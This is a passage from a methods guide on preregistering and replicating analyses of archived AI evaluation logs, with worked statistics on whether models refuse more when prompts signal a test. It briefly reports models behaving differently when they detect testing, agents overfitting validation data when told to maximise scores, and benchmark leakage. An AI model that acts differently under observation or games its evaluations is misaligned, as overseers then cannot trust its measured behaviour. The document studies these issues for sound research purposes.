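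Thompson and colleagues suggest that a dataset's owners publish a description of it, then allow a grace period for others to register analyses before releasing the data. An AI lab could easily do this with a new set of logs. A researcher can also register an analysis plan for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Weston and colleagues think that reused data can confirm a hypothesis, provided that researchers disclose what they already knew. Readers should then have less confidence in an analysis if prior knowledge helped shape it. Weston and colleagues also point out that every preregistration depends on trust, even with new data, because a researcher can file the plan after finishing the study.

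That last argument is especially strong in AI research. Surveying thousands of people takes months and is hard to hide, but a researcher can run many AI experiments in an afternoon and "preregister" them the next morning. A plan registered before new AI runs therefore proves less than one registered before a large survey, and what the researcher knew when choosing the test matters more than the age of the data.

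The Center for Open Science, the non-profit behind the Open Science Framework, describes a large grey area in which researchers know something about the data but not everything. It asks researchers to disclose what they know so that others can judge, but doesn't rule on which kinds of knowledge are acceptable. In *Preregistration of secondary data analysis*, van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues (2021) advise researchers who already know how two variables are related in a dataset not to run a confirmatory test of that relationship on the same data. They allow a confirmatory test when the researcher has only indirect knowledge, as long as the researcher reports that knowledge.

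Someone could try thirty analyses in secret and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro would have researchers disclose their earlier tests, so that anyone hiding them would have to lie in a dated record. A Registered Report is a stronger safeguard. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers run the analysis and agrees in principle to publish whatever the result. Reviewers often ask for changes, so a secretly finished analysis may no longer match the approved plan.

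Registered Reports can use existing data. *The influence of minority stress-related experiences on mental wellbeing* (2023), for example, tests confirmatory hypotheses on a survey of adolescents. The researchers declared that they had already used the data and had found signs that wellbeing differed between gender and sexual minority adolescents and their peers.

These safeguards mainly help honest researchers, who might otherwise adjust an analysis to fit the data without noticing. Someone determined to cheat could get around any of them.

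### An analyst who has read only a summary table

Suppose an analyst has read the summary table in the paper that introduced the invented archive, but hasn't opened any transcripts. On the strict view, any analysis of the archive is now exploratory, whatever the table contains. Under van den Akker and colleagues' rule, the contents matter:

| What the table shows | What the analyst can still test |
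|---|---|
| Pass rates for each model and task type | Whether models refuse more when there are signs of a test |
| Refusal rates for each task type, and how common the signs are in each | Only whether signs make a difference within a task type |
| Refusal rates with and without signs, within each task type | Nothing about this question on this archive |

Pass rates give an analyst indirect knowledge of refusals. Refusals can lower a model's score, so an analyst who sees that one model fails nearly every security task may guess that it refuses them. Dropping that model could then change the result in a direction the analyst can predict. The analyst can still run a confirmatory test, but should disclose having seen the pass rates and justify any exclusion on other grounds.

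An uneven mix of tasks can create a gap in refusals even if the signs have no effect, as in the earlier example of security and office tasks. The analyst could calculate that gap from the second table, so registering it as a prediction would not test whether the signs have an effect. The analyst could instead register a prediction about the comparison within each task type, which is still unknown.

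The strict view treats all three analysts alike, although one knows the answer and another knows almost nothing about it. Its advantage is that it depends on when an archive became public, which readers can check, rather than on what analysts say they have read. A reasonable compromise is to call the first analyst's test confirmatory but mention the pass rates next to the result as well as in the registered plan.

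### Three templates

The Center for Open Science's template for secondary data has 25 questions. Van den Akker and colleagues explain each one using a long-running survey of people who left Wisconsin high schools in 1957. The template covers prior knowledge well, with each author listing their earlier work with the data, what they know about the variables, and when they first downloaded and opened the files. Mertens and Krypotos offer a ten-question alternative, but it has no specific questions about outliers or robustness checks.

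The main gap in the 25-question template, when it is used for old logs, is that no question covers measuring a variable by having a language model label transcripts. The template was designed for data such as survey answers, where the variables are already in the file.

Under Vaccaro's template for preregistering experiments with AI agents, researchers record the exact prompts, model versions and settings, the rule for handling refusals, and the prompt and version of any model that scores the answers. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. But they must confirm that data collection hasn't begun, which nobody using old logs can do. An analyst reusing logs could replace that statement with a list of what each team member has already seen, and could copy the original prompts and settings from the logs if they were recorded.

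*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) divides an AI evaluation into six phases. The evaluators register a plan at the end of the third phase and a final report explaining every deviation from it at the end of the sixth. The outline allows for existing data, but mostly treats them as something to obtain and check for quality.

PREP-Eval has evaluators explore the data, look for unexpected patterns and adjust the plan before running the planned analysis. This step is risky for anyone reusing logs, because evaluators who can already see the refusal rates may let them influence the choice of analysis, which is the forking-paths problem. They would have to report the changes, but the original error rate would no longer apply. An analyst could keep this step and hide the outcome until the plan is final.

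The best starting point for old logs is probably the Center for Open Science template, with Vaccaro's questions about scoring models and PREP-Eval's final report added.

### What to put in the plan

The plan should start by listing what each person has already seen. Weston et al. recommend disclosing every statistic or chart that involves at least one of the study's variables, including unpublished ones. For model outputs, the list should also cover transcripts that people have read, leaderboards, and striking examples shared on social media. If an AI assistant summarised some of the transcripts, the analyst should count those as seen. Van den Akker et al. also include relevant work by the researchers' close colleagues, since knowledge spreads within a research group.

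The plan can also record **access dates and the data version**. Some data owners send an email when they grant access, and Weston and colleagues suggest publishing it. An email dated after the plan is decent evidence that the researcher hadn't used the files when writing the plan, at least if the archive isn't freely downloadable. The version matters because owners correct scores and remove faulty runs. To identify the version, the analyst can record a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

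A good hypothesis specifies the direction of the effect and the smallest effect that would matter. Because the sample size is already fixed, the analyst should also calculate the smallest effect detectable with the archived data.

Exclusions are hard to plan without looking at the data. Physicists solve a similar problem with blind analysis, which Weston and colleagues recommend for reused data. A colleague could shuffle the refusal labels among the transcripts to remove any real link between refusals and signs of a test. The analyst then writes and debugs the code on the shuffled copy, registers the plan, and runs the same code once on the real labels.

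The plan needs the scanner's full prompt, its exact model version, the label threshold, and a rule for transcripts the scanner fails to label. Someone has to read transcripts to write a good prompt, so those transcripts should come from another archive or be excluded from the test.

The plan also has to specify the **unit of analysis**, such as tasks or transcripts, and the **statistical test**. Attaching the code is the clearest way to do this. Weston and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce more than 60 published economics studies that succeeded for fewer than half, many of them only with the original authors' help.

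A **decision rule** states in advance which results will count as support for the hypothesis. Without one, researchers tend to relax their standards. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a finding that researchers describe almost 40% of p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 as "marginally significant". In their worked example, each of three tests counts as support only if its p-value is below 0.01 and its effect exceeds a stated minimum. The hypothesis is fully supported if all three tests pass and partly supported if one or two do.

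Finally, the plan should explain how the analyst will report **deviations**. Departing from the plan is acceptable, and sometimes necessary, if the analyst discloses the change and the reason for it. Readers also need to know whether the analyst had seen the results before making the change.

### A sample plan for the refusal question

Suppose the archive's signs of a test are all in the task prompts, so every run of a task either has them or doesn't. Two analysts could register this plan:

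| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Analyst A has read the paper's table of pass rates and counted the prompts with signs of a test: 12 of 15 security tasks and 3 of 15 office tasks. Analyst B has read nothing about the archive. Neither has seen any model's replies. |
| Access | A downloaded the archive on 2 November 2026. B has not downloaded it. |
| Data version | Release 1.1, with the file's hash attached. |
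| Hypothesis | The four models refuse more often when a task's prompt contains signs of a test than on tasks of the same type without them. |
| Outcome | A refusal is a run in which the model declines the task and never attempts it. |
| Exclusions | Runs that crashed before the model's first reply. |
| Scanner | An open-weight model with a recorded version and a prompt developed on another archive. It reads transcripts with the signs deleted. |
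| Scanner check | People who can't see the signs label 100 random transcripts from tasks with signs and 100 from tasks without. If the scanner's error in the refusal rate differs between the two groups by more than 5 points, people label the whole archive. |
| Unit of analysis | The task, using its average refusal rate. |
| Test | Calculate the gap between tasks with and without signs for each task type, and average the two gaps. Compare the result with every possible reassignment of the signs within task types. |
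| Decision rule | The hypothesis is supported if the one-sided p-value is below 0.05 and the gap is at least 5 points. |
| Other specifications | Repeat the test counting partial refusals, and again without the exclusion. Report both results. |
| Deviations | List each change with its date, its reason, and whether the analysts had seen refusal rates by gap or task. |

The test reassigns the signs among the tasks of each type. There are 455 ways to choose 12 of the 15 security tasks and 455 ways to choose 3 of the 15 office tasks, so there are 207,025 combinations. The p-value is the share of these combinations with a gap at least as large as the real one.

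While writing the plan, before anyone labels a transcript, the analysts can see that the archive has too few tasks to detect a small effect. Suppose refusal rates among tasks of the same type have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the gap within one task type is 15 × √(1/12 + 1/3), or about 9.7 points. Averaging the gaps for the two types reduces the standard error to about 6.8 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap would have to be about 2.5 standard errors, or 17 points. If the analysts expect a smaller gap, they should probably find more tasks first. Even a significant result would show only an association, because nobody assigned the signs to tasks at random.

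Another objection is that any single specification is arbitrary. For example, the analysts could reasonably have counted partial refusals in the main test. Vaccaro accepts that one specification can't establish a general result, and suggests registering a whole set of specifications with a rule for combining them. The sample plan does this on a small scale, naming one main test and two others to report. Registering a larger set would keep the analysts from dropping inconvenient results later, but they could still choose a favourable set at the start.

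### Keeping later analyses separate from registered ones

Researchers who register a plan can still explore the data afterwards. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) is a good model for reporting both planned and exploratory analyses. Wang studied whether praise in a tool's description makes AI agents more likely to choose that tool. In each trial, an agent read two descriptions and had to pick one tool.

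Under Wang's decision rule, praise would count as effective only if four kinds of praise together significantly increased an agent's choices of the tool, and at least two of the four also did so separately. Wang finalised the analysis on 11 applications, such as email and web search, and then ran it once on three others. On those three, the combined praise raised choices by 35 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 31 for GPT-5.4-mini, but no single kind had a significant effect. Wang therefore reported that the three applications didn't support the hypothesis, and added that the test on them could reliably detect a single kind's effect only if it was at least 16 to 26 points. Without the rule, Wang could easily have reported the 35-point increase as confirmation.

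A later analysis produced one of the most interesting findings. Wang had registered the hypothesis that praise leads agents to choose tools that can't do the job. For GPT-5.4-nano, combined praise increased such choices by an average of 13 points across the first 11 applications, but the result didn't meet the registered rule. Wang then split the applications by the type of limit that made a tool unsuitable. In the seven where the limit was a region or language, the model never chose the unsuitable tool. In the four where it was a number, such as a maximum file size, praise raised wrong choices from 16% to 51%. This 35-point increase in four of the 11 applications accounts for the 13-point average.

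This split used data that Wang already had, so it has the same risks as any other reuse. Wang labels it post hoc wherever it appears and says that the later analyses don't change any registered verdict. Readers can therefore treat the split as a promising explanation that needs its own test.

Wang's registration has some weaknesses. The plan is in Wang's own code repository instead of an independent registry, so readers have to trust its date. Wang also changed the plan's main models and statistical method before collecting the main data, but lists these changes. The registered results are still provisional because two independent raters hadn't finished checking whether any of the praise made factual claims.

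### Does preregistration change results?

Psychologists adopted preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications.

The evidence that preregistration helps is mixed. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, and cites three papers on psychology. One of these, *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024), is more cautious. It compared preregistered psychology studies with others and found benefits for statistical power and research impact, but no robust evidence that preregistration prevents researchers from searching for significant results or inventing hypotheses afterwards.

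Such comparisons are also observational. Researchers who choose to preregister may already be more careful, or may test riskier ideas. Registered Reports could contain more null results simply because journals agree to publish them, even if researchers analyse their data the same way. Vaccaro and Carro and colleagues argue mostly by analogy with fields such as psychology and medicine, so the size of any benefit for AI research, and for old logs in particular, is unknown.

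Weston and colleagues warn that many plans are too vague to rule out a search for significance, and that published papers may not follow their plans. The argument for preregistering an analysis of old logs is therefore mainly logical. If the analyst specifies the test in a detailed plan before knowing the result, and then follows the plan, the result can't influence the choice of test.

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistering AI experiments is worthwhile. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions and report one. Vaccaro compares AI experiments to meta-analyses, in which researchers combine published studies. Reanalysing the literature costs almost nothing, yet registering meta-analyses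 is now widely accepted.

The comparison fits old logs even better than new experiments. Horton and colleagues have a point when a sceptical reader can rerun an experiment for a dollar. But a reader can't rerun a model its company has withdrawn, and may not have the $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on their agent runs. An analyst can still test hundreds of hypotheses on the existing logs for very little money.

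Preregistration takes time, and Carro and colleagues advise against using their protocol for purely exploratory work or on very short deadlines. It is feasible for other work. Carro and colleagues note that UK AISI already preregisters evaluations, partly to speed up its work. Wang carried out two preregistered studies of AI agents without dedicated funding. Both studies collected new data, so Wang didn't have to show what they already knew about an existing dataset.

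## Confirming a finding on data that did not suggest it

An analyst who notices a pattern while reading transcripts can register a plan to test it, but the test needs data that played no part in suggesting the pattern. There are four common sources, and each rules out different explanations:

| Source of new data | What a successful retest makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out part of the same archive | The analyst found a fluke by searching | Confounds, selection effects and scanner errors that run through the whole archive |
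| New runs of the same prompts | The pattern came from chance variation between runs, or from which runs the team kept | Confounds in the prompts |
| New prompts | The pattern depended on particular tasks or wording | Whether other models behave the same way |
| New models | The pattern was peculiar to the original models | Confounds in the prompts, if the analyst reuses them |

### Why a split keeps the archive's flaws

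In the earlier example of security and office tasks, models refuse 25% of the time when there are signs of a test and 10% when there are none, purely because of the mix of tasks. Suppose an analyst explores half of the tasks and holds out the other half for a retest. If both halves have the same mix of tasks, the held-out half will also show refusal rates of about 25% and 10%, and the retest will seem to confirm the finding even though the mix of tasks still causes the difference.

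Splitting the data doesn't remove selection effects either. In the archive whose owners dropped every failed run without a suspicious-language flag, all the failures in any held-out part will have flags. Rerunning the same prompts would correct this if the team kept every run. It wouldn't correct the gap in refusals, because the security prompts would still contain most of the signs of a test. To correct that, the analyst needs new prompts in which these signs are equally common in both kinds of task.

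Old prompts also become less useful once models have trained on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. A new model might pass an old task, or recognise it as a test, only because it saw the task in training.

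### Splitting by task instead of by transcript

The easiest way to split an archive in half is to assign each transcript at random, but this puts near-duplicates in both halves. Each task in the invented archive has 40 transcripts, so about 20 would land in each half. If refusals in two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the tasks' refusal rates in the two halves will have a correlation of about 0.95, making the held-out half almost a copy of the first.

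Suppose the analyst notices that models often refuse the three tasks that mention an audit. A random split of the transcripts would put the same three tasks in the held-out half. A retest there would show that models refuse those tasks just as often, but it would provide very little evidence about audits in general.

This leak can be large in real agent data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) trained a classifier to spot attacks from metadata about agents' tool calls. Its AUROC was 0.898 with a random split but 0.640 when the training and test sets shared no tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so the classifier could do well on the random split by recognising the task. Adding the content of the calls narrowed the difference, but the AUROC was still 0.992 with the random split and 0.891 with no shared tasks.

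*GRADE* (2026), which represents agent runs as graphs, checked its results for the same problem by holding out whole tasks. One reported gain was no longer established, and another shrank to about 60% of its original size. The paper's largest gain came from a dataset with too few repeated tasks for this check to be informative.

The same rule applies to other groups of related records. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, recommends keeping all of a patient's samples on one side of a split. It cites a survey that found various kinds of leaks in hundreds of papers across 17 fields. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI tutors give in to mistaken students, grouped its questions into families because variants of one question share a core. It used 108 families to refine the scoring rubric and kept 252 for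 the main results.

Splitting by transcript is sometimes reasonable. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns when an agent is about to fail, split its data so that every held-out task also appeared in training. That is a sensible test for a monitor that will be used on the same tasks again, but it doesn't show how well the monitor would work on new ones.

A claim about models in general requires held-out models, preferably from different families. If the claim covers both new tasks and new models, the analyst has to hold out both. In the invented archive, the analyst could explore two models on 15 tasks, then test the finding on the other two models and the other 15 tasks. Each part would have 300 transcripts. The remaining 600 would be unsuitable for the test because they share either a task or a model with the explored part.

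The analyst should make the split before anyone reads a transcript, writes a scanner prompt or plots a result. A colleague can assign the tasks at random within each type and keep the held-out files. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of whether AI models can predict share prices, used a stricter version. Software kept the 2026 prices locked until it had checked a combined hash of the study's plan, settings and analysis code. It also logged each time anyone read the prices.

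Splitting a small archive makes it harder to detect small differences. The sample plan in the previous section could reliably detect a gap of about 17 percentage points using all 30 tasks, but with 15 the gap would have to be about 24 points. An analyst with so few tasks may do better to explore the whole archive and pay for new runs to confirm what they find.

### Why selected effects shrink

Even a real effect will usually look smaller on retest if the analyst chose it because it was large or significant. Suppose signs in a prompt that it is a test raise the true refusal rate from 10% to 17.5%, and an analysis estimates the difference with a standard error of 5 points. An increase is significant at the 5% level only if the estimate exceeds 9.8 points, so every significant increase overstates the true effect of 7.5 points. Significant estimates average about 13 points, and roughly a fifth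 of them are 15 points or more.

Statistically significant results tend to overstate the effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. It is worst in studies with low power, meaning a low probability of a significant result when the effect is real. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a significant result from a study with 13% power overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation with 6% power, where the factor was 9.7 and 24% of the significant results had the wrong sign.

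Searching through many effects makes the problem worse. *The projack* describes a study that tested 480,000 genetic markers for links to the skin disease psoriasis. A larger replication remeasured ten of the most significant markers, and all ten had weaker effects than in the original study. The strongest original effect shrank comparatively little, so a large first estimate isn't always badly inflated.

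*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) recommends shrinking statistically significant estimates towards zero, because they tend to exaggerate the true effect. It also points out that a stricter significance threshold can increase the exaggeration, because only larger estimates pass it. Correcting for multiple tests reduces false positives but can therefore make the surviving effects look bigger than they are.

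### How many transcripts a retest needs

Suppose the exploratory analysis found refusal rates of 25% and 10%, and the analyst wants 80% power to detect that gap at the 5% level. The usual formula for the number of independent transcripts per group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.25 and *p*₂ = 0.10, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.2775 and the squared gap is 0.0225, which gives about 97 transcripts per group.

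If the true rates are 17.5% and 10%, a retest of that size has only about 33% power, so it would miss the real effect about two times out of three. The analyst might then wrongly conclude that the first finding was false. Reaching 80% power would take about 327 transcripts per group. It is therefore safer to base the sample size on the smallest effect that would matter than on the first estimate.

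These figures assume independent transcripts. If each task is either in the group with signs or in the group without them, repeated runs of a task add much less information than new tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the original 25% against 10% comparison needs:

| Runs per task | Tasks per group | Transcripts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 10 | 54 | 540 |
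| 40 | 50 | 2,000 |

Even with unlimited repeated runs, the analyst would need at least about 49 tasks per group, and the invented archive has only 30 tasks in total. Far fewer tasks may be enough if the analyst reruns every task both with and without the signs.

The cheapest choice depends on whether tasks or runs cost more. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of about $1.84 per agent run. At that price, the 194 runs in the first row would cost about $360 and the 4,000 runs in the last row about $7,400. But the first row requires almost twice as many tasks, and writing a good agent task can take days.

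### A holdout that can answer more than one question

A held-out set provides an unbiased test only once. If the analyst changes the hypothesis after seeing the result and tests it on the same data, the new hypothesis is partly based on the data used to test it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They randomly generated 10,000 variables and a set of labels, and gave a simulated analyst 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 as a holdout. The analyst kept the variables that were correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data, but this one appeared to be over 63% accurate on the holdout.

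Their solution, Thresholdout, lets the analyst explore the training data freely but puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst sends it queries, each of which asks for an average between 0 and 1. For example, a query might ask how often a rule correctly predicts whether a model will refuse. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Someone sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. The algorithm adds random noise to the threshold.
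2. For each query, the algorithm calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout, and adds fresh noise to the threshold before comparing them.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout average plus some noise. It also reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
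5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is about 4 percentage points. If a rule is right 72% of the time in the training set and 70% in the holdout, the analyst gets 72%. If it is right only 61% of the time in the holdout, the analyst gets a figure near 61% and uses one unit of the budget.

The noise keeps any single record from having much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy. An analyst who can't detect the quirks of individual records can't easily build a hypothesis around them. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables were related to the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier.

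In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) argues that preregistration is too restrictive for complex analyses and that tools should adapt to the way analysts work. The number of queries on which the training set and holdout disagree is limited, but the limit can grow roughly with the square of the number of records in the holdout. Queries on which the two sets agree don't count toward the limit, so analysts can make vastly more of them.

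The mathematical guarantee is hard to use with agent logs, however. For ten queries, a maximum error of 10 points and 95% confidence, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof requires about a million independent records, even with a budget of one. They say the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiment, but an archive with 30 tasks is still much too small for the guarantee. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that covers more kinds of hypotheses and suits a final check before publication.

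### What happened when people reused test sets anyway

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, usually without protection against overfitting, but the damage has been smaller than theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image collections. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. The study attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little sign of substantial overfitting.

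In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the harm of choosing training settings on the test set instead of a separate validation set. Using the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but in most cases by less than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed as long as every model's settings were chosen the same way.

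One possible explanation is that successful methods are simple. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models using feedback from a validation set. A fresh agent could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token description, which is too short to contain many quirks of the validation data. Telling the first agent only whether each attempt was an improvement worked about as well as giving it full scores. But when agents had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did more than 10% better on those data than on a holdout.

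More detailed feedback also makes overfitting easier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions. When the attacker could see only new record scores, its final entry was a false winner in 49% of trials on average, meaning that it came first on the reused test set but not on held-out data. The figure rose to 95% when the attacker could see each entry's task-by-task results, unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

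Tests of behavioural hypotheses resemble the riskier cases because an archive offers many behaviours to examine, and an analyst usually sees far more than one bit of feedback about each. The reassuring results also mostly concern rankings, which stay correct if reuse inflates every score equally, but the same inflation can bias a significance test. A bias of half a standard error raises the test's false positive rate from 5% to about 8%, and a bias of one standard error raises it to about 17%. The held-out tasks in a small archive are best used only once.

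### Registering a test for a model that doesn't exist yet

Future models offer a supply of data that nobody can have searched. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, turn this into a protocol against p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result:

1. The researcher settles the prompts, model settings and analysis using current models.
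2. The researcher registers all of these, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It can name model families and set limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unusable answers. It should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family or withdraws an old one.

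Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-written, and the researchers presumed all were human-written. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged whether the first or second day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a hack when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

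| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

They also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced hacks on the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

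The result for the food diaries depends on a low bar. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would choose the second day at least 53 times about 31% of the time, so many of the "hacks" could be noise. The full results support this, since 24% of the 184 usable diary results passed the bar, and a combination that had just passed did so again on the next model only 27% of the time. Searching for a good combination therefore gave almost no advantage on the next model, which is the protocol's aim. But 27% is still a high false positive rate, so the protocol also needs a proper significance test. For the diaries, that would mean a bar of 59%. Only two results reached it, and neither did so again on the next model.

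Some hacks on the peer reviews were more persistent when tested on a new model. About 12% of all results passed that test, compared with 26% of the hacks. Four of the six hacks that passed used prompts that asked about ten reviews at once. Testing on a new model can't protect against a flaw in the prompt that affects many models in the same way.

Thomas and colleagues found that at least 60% of the hacks still failed when they assumed a researcher would deliberately register the most promising combination. When they looked at each company's models separately, the figure was at least 50%, though some of these samples were very small. They also resampled the diaries to create real effects, and the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

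A researcher could also wait for a new model without registering anything, but would then be free to search again. Four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one hack.

This evaluation used language models to label existing texts. The equivalent for an archive of transcripts would be to scan it with the next model. That would test whether the finding depends on the choice of scanner, but the transcripts would still contain the same flukes and confounds. Studying the next model's own behaviour is a broader test because it produces new transcripts, but a failure to replicate is harder to interpret because the new model may really behave differently.

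### What a failed retest means

Suppose signs that a model was being tested seemed to raise refusals by 15 points in the archive but had no significant effect on a new model. The original finding may have been false, or the effect may be real but too small for the retest to detect. The new model may also differ from the old ones, or the analyst may have changed something else, such as the scaffold, the scanner or the model's settings.

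The margin of error helps in assessing the second possibility. A retest that estimates a gap of 3 points, give or take 4, is strong evidence against a 15-point effect under the new conditions. An estimate of 3 points, give or take 15, is inconclusive because it is compatible with both no effect and the original 15-point effect.

To find out whether the models differ, the analyst can rerun the original model alongside the new one, with the same prompts and scanner:

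| Original model, new runs | New model | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The finding holds for both models |
| Effect | No effect | The models differ |
| No effect | No effect | The original finding was false or depended on something in the old setup |
| No effect | Effect | The new model's result is a new finding, which needs its own test |

Each entry in this table should be based on an estimate precise enough to rule out the alternative. A significant effect in one model and a nonsignificant effect in the other don't show that the effects differ. If the gaps are 15 and 7 points, each with a standard error of 5, only the first is significant. But the difference between the gaps is 8 points, with a standard error of about 7.1 and a p-value of 0.26.

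If the company has retired the original model, nobody can fill in the first column. Tasks that the analyst held out before reading the archive are then especially valuable because they may be the only unseen evidence about that model. Another team's logs of the same model could also help if they include suitable prompts.

The analyst can still check the new setup if some of the archive's other models are available. Suppose three of the four models in the invented archive still run, and all three show about the same effect as before. The new setup then probably works, so if the fourth model's successor doesn't show the effect, the reason is more likely to be a difference between the fourth model and its successor. If the three no longer show the effect either, the problem is probably in the original finding or the new setup, although a company may also have changed a model without renaming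 it.

Without such a check, a failure to replicate the finding on a newer model is evidence against the claim that models in general refuse more when they see signs of a test, but only weak evidence about the retired model. The analyst can still report what the retired model did in the archived runs, but should describe the explanation as untested.

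## What a dataset of model outputs should record for later users

A team that collects logs usually knows details the logs leave out, such as why it dropped 40 runs, but may have forgotten them three years later. The best time to record these details is when the team releases the data.

### Ten things to write down

Each entry in this table answers a question that a later user is likely to have:

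| What to record | Mistake that becomes easy without it |
|---|---|
| Original purpose | Treating runs collected to test a monitor as a sample of ordinary behaviour |
| How the team wrote and chose the prompts | Crediting one property of the prompts with an effect of their source or difficulty |
| Exact model version and settings | Treating two different models as one because they share a name |
| System prompt and tools | Calling an action disobedient when the agent's instructions allowed it |
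| Retries and exclusions | Underestimating any behaviour that makes runs crash |
| Scorer and its version | Mistaking a change in grading for a change in the model |
| Task families | Counting near-copies of a task as independent evidence |
| Which values are measured and which are estimated | Mistaking errors in someone's guesses for real variation |
| Known faults | Building a finding on broken tasks |
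| Release terms | Republishing private text, or training a model on test items |

The scorer alone can greatly change a result. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model with two published scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because of the evaluation software.

They also reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, on three models and compared the results item by item. They could not compare one benchmark because the data's rows had been reordered, so the same procedure selected different test items. On another, the official records for the open model Pythia contained empty answers with scores of zero, while the rerun produced text and low but non-zero scores. Someone with only the official scores would have blamed the model for a fault in how it was served. Dataset owners should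 therefore publish the exact items and outputs as well as the procedure for producing them.

Even careful teams can leave exclusions unexplained. After the filtering and balance check described earlier, Dubois and colleagues had 1,247 transcripts from four models. That number isn't divisible by four, so the models can't all have contributed equally. Counts of each model's runs before and after each filter would show where the imbalance arose.

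Each field also needs a clear name and a definition, as the confusion over METR's "human_source" field showed. Batzner and colleagues describe a similar problem with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 on one text if the software averages over tokens and 8.79 if it averages over words, so a column headed "perplexity" could contain either figure.

### From datasheets to Evaluation Cards

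The best-known early proposal for documenting datasets is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they behave and what they are for. Dataset creators answer questions about the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Other researchers then wrote similar templates for models, benchmarks and audits.

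A datasheet would cover most of the table above. But the format was designed with training data in mind, so it has no specific questions about system prompts, sampling settings, retries or scorer versions.

Few people fill in such forms. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, attribute this to the effort of retyping what evaluators have already written elsewhere. Their system fills in most of the card automatically from existing databases. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to decide what the card should include, and extracted 730 recommendations, which they sorted into five stages: design, preparation, execution, later use and publication.

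The online version covers only what evaluators tend to publish. For each benchmark, it has 28 fields, including the goal, the data source, known limitations and licensing. It also runs four checks:

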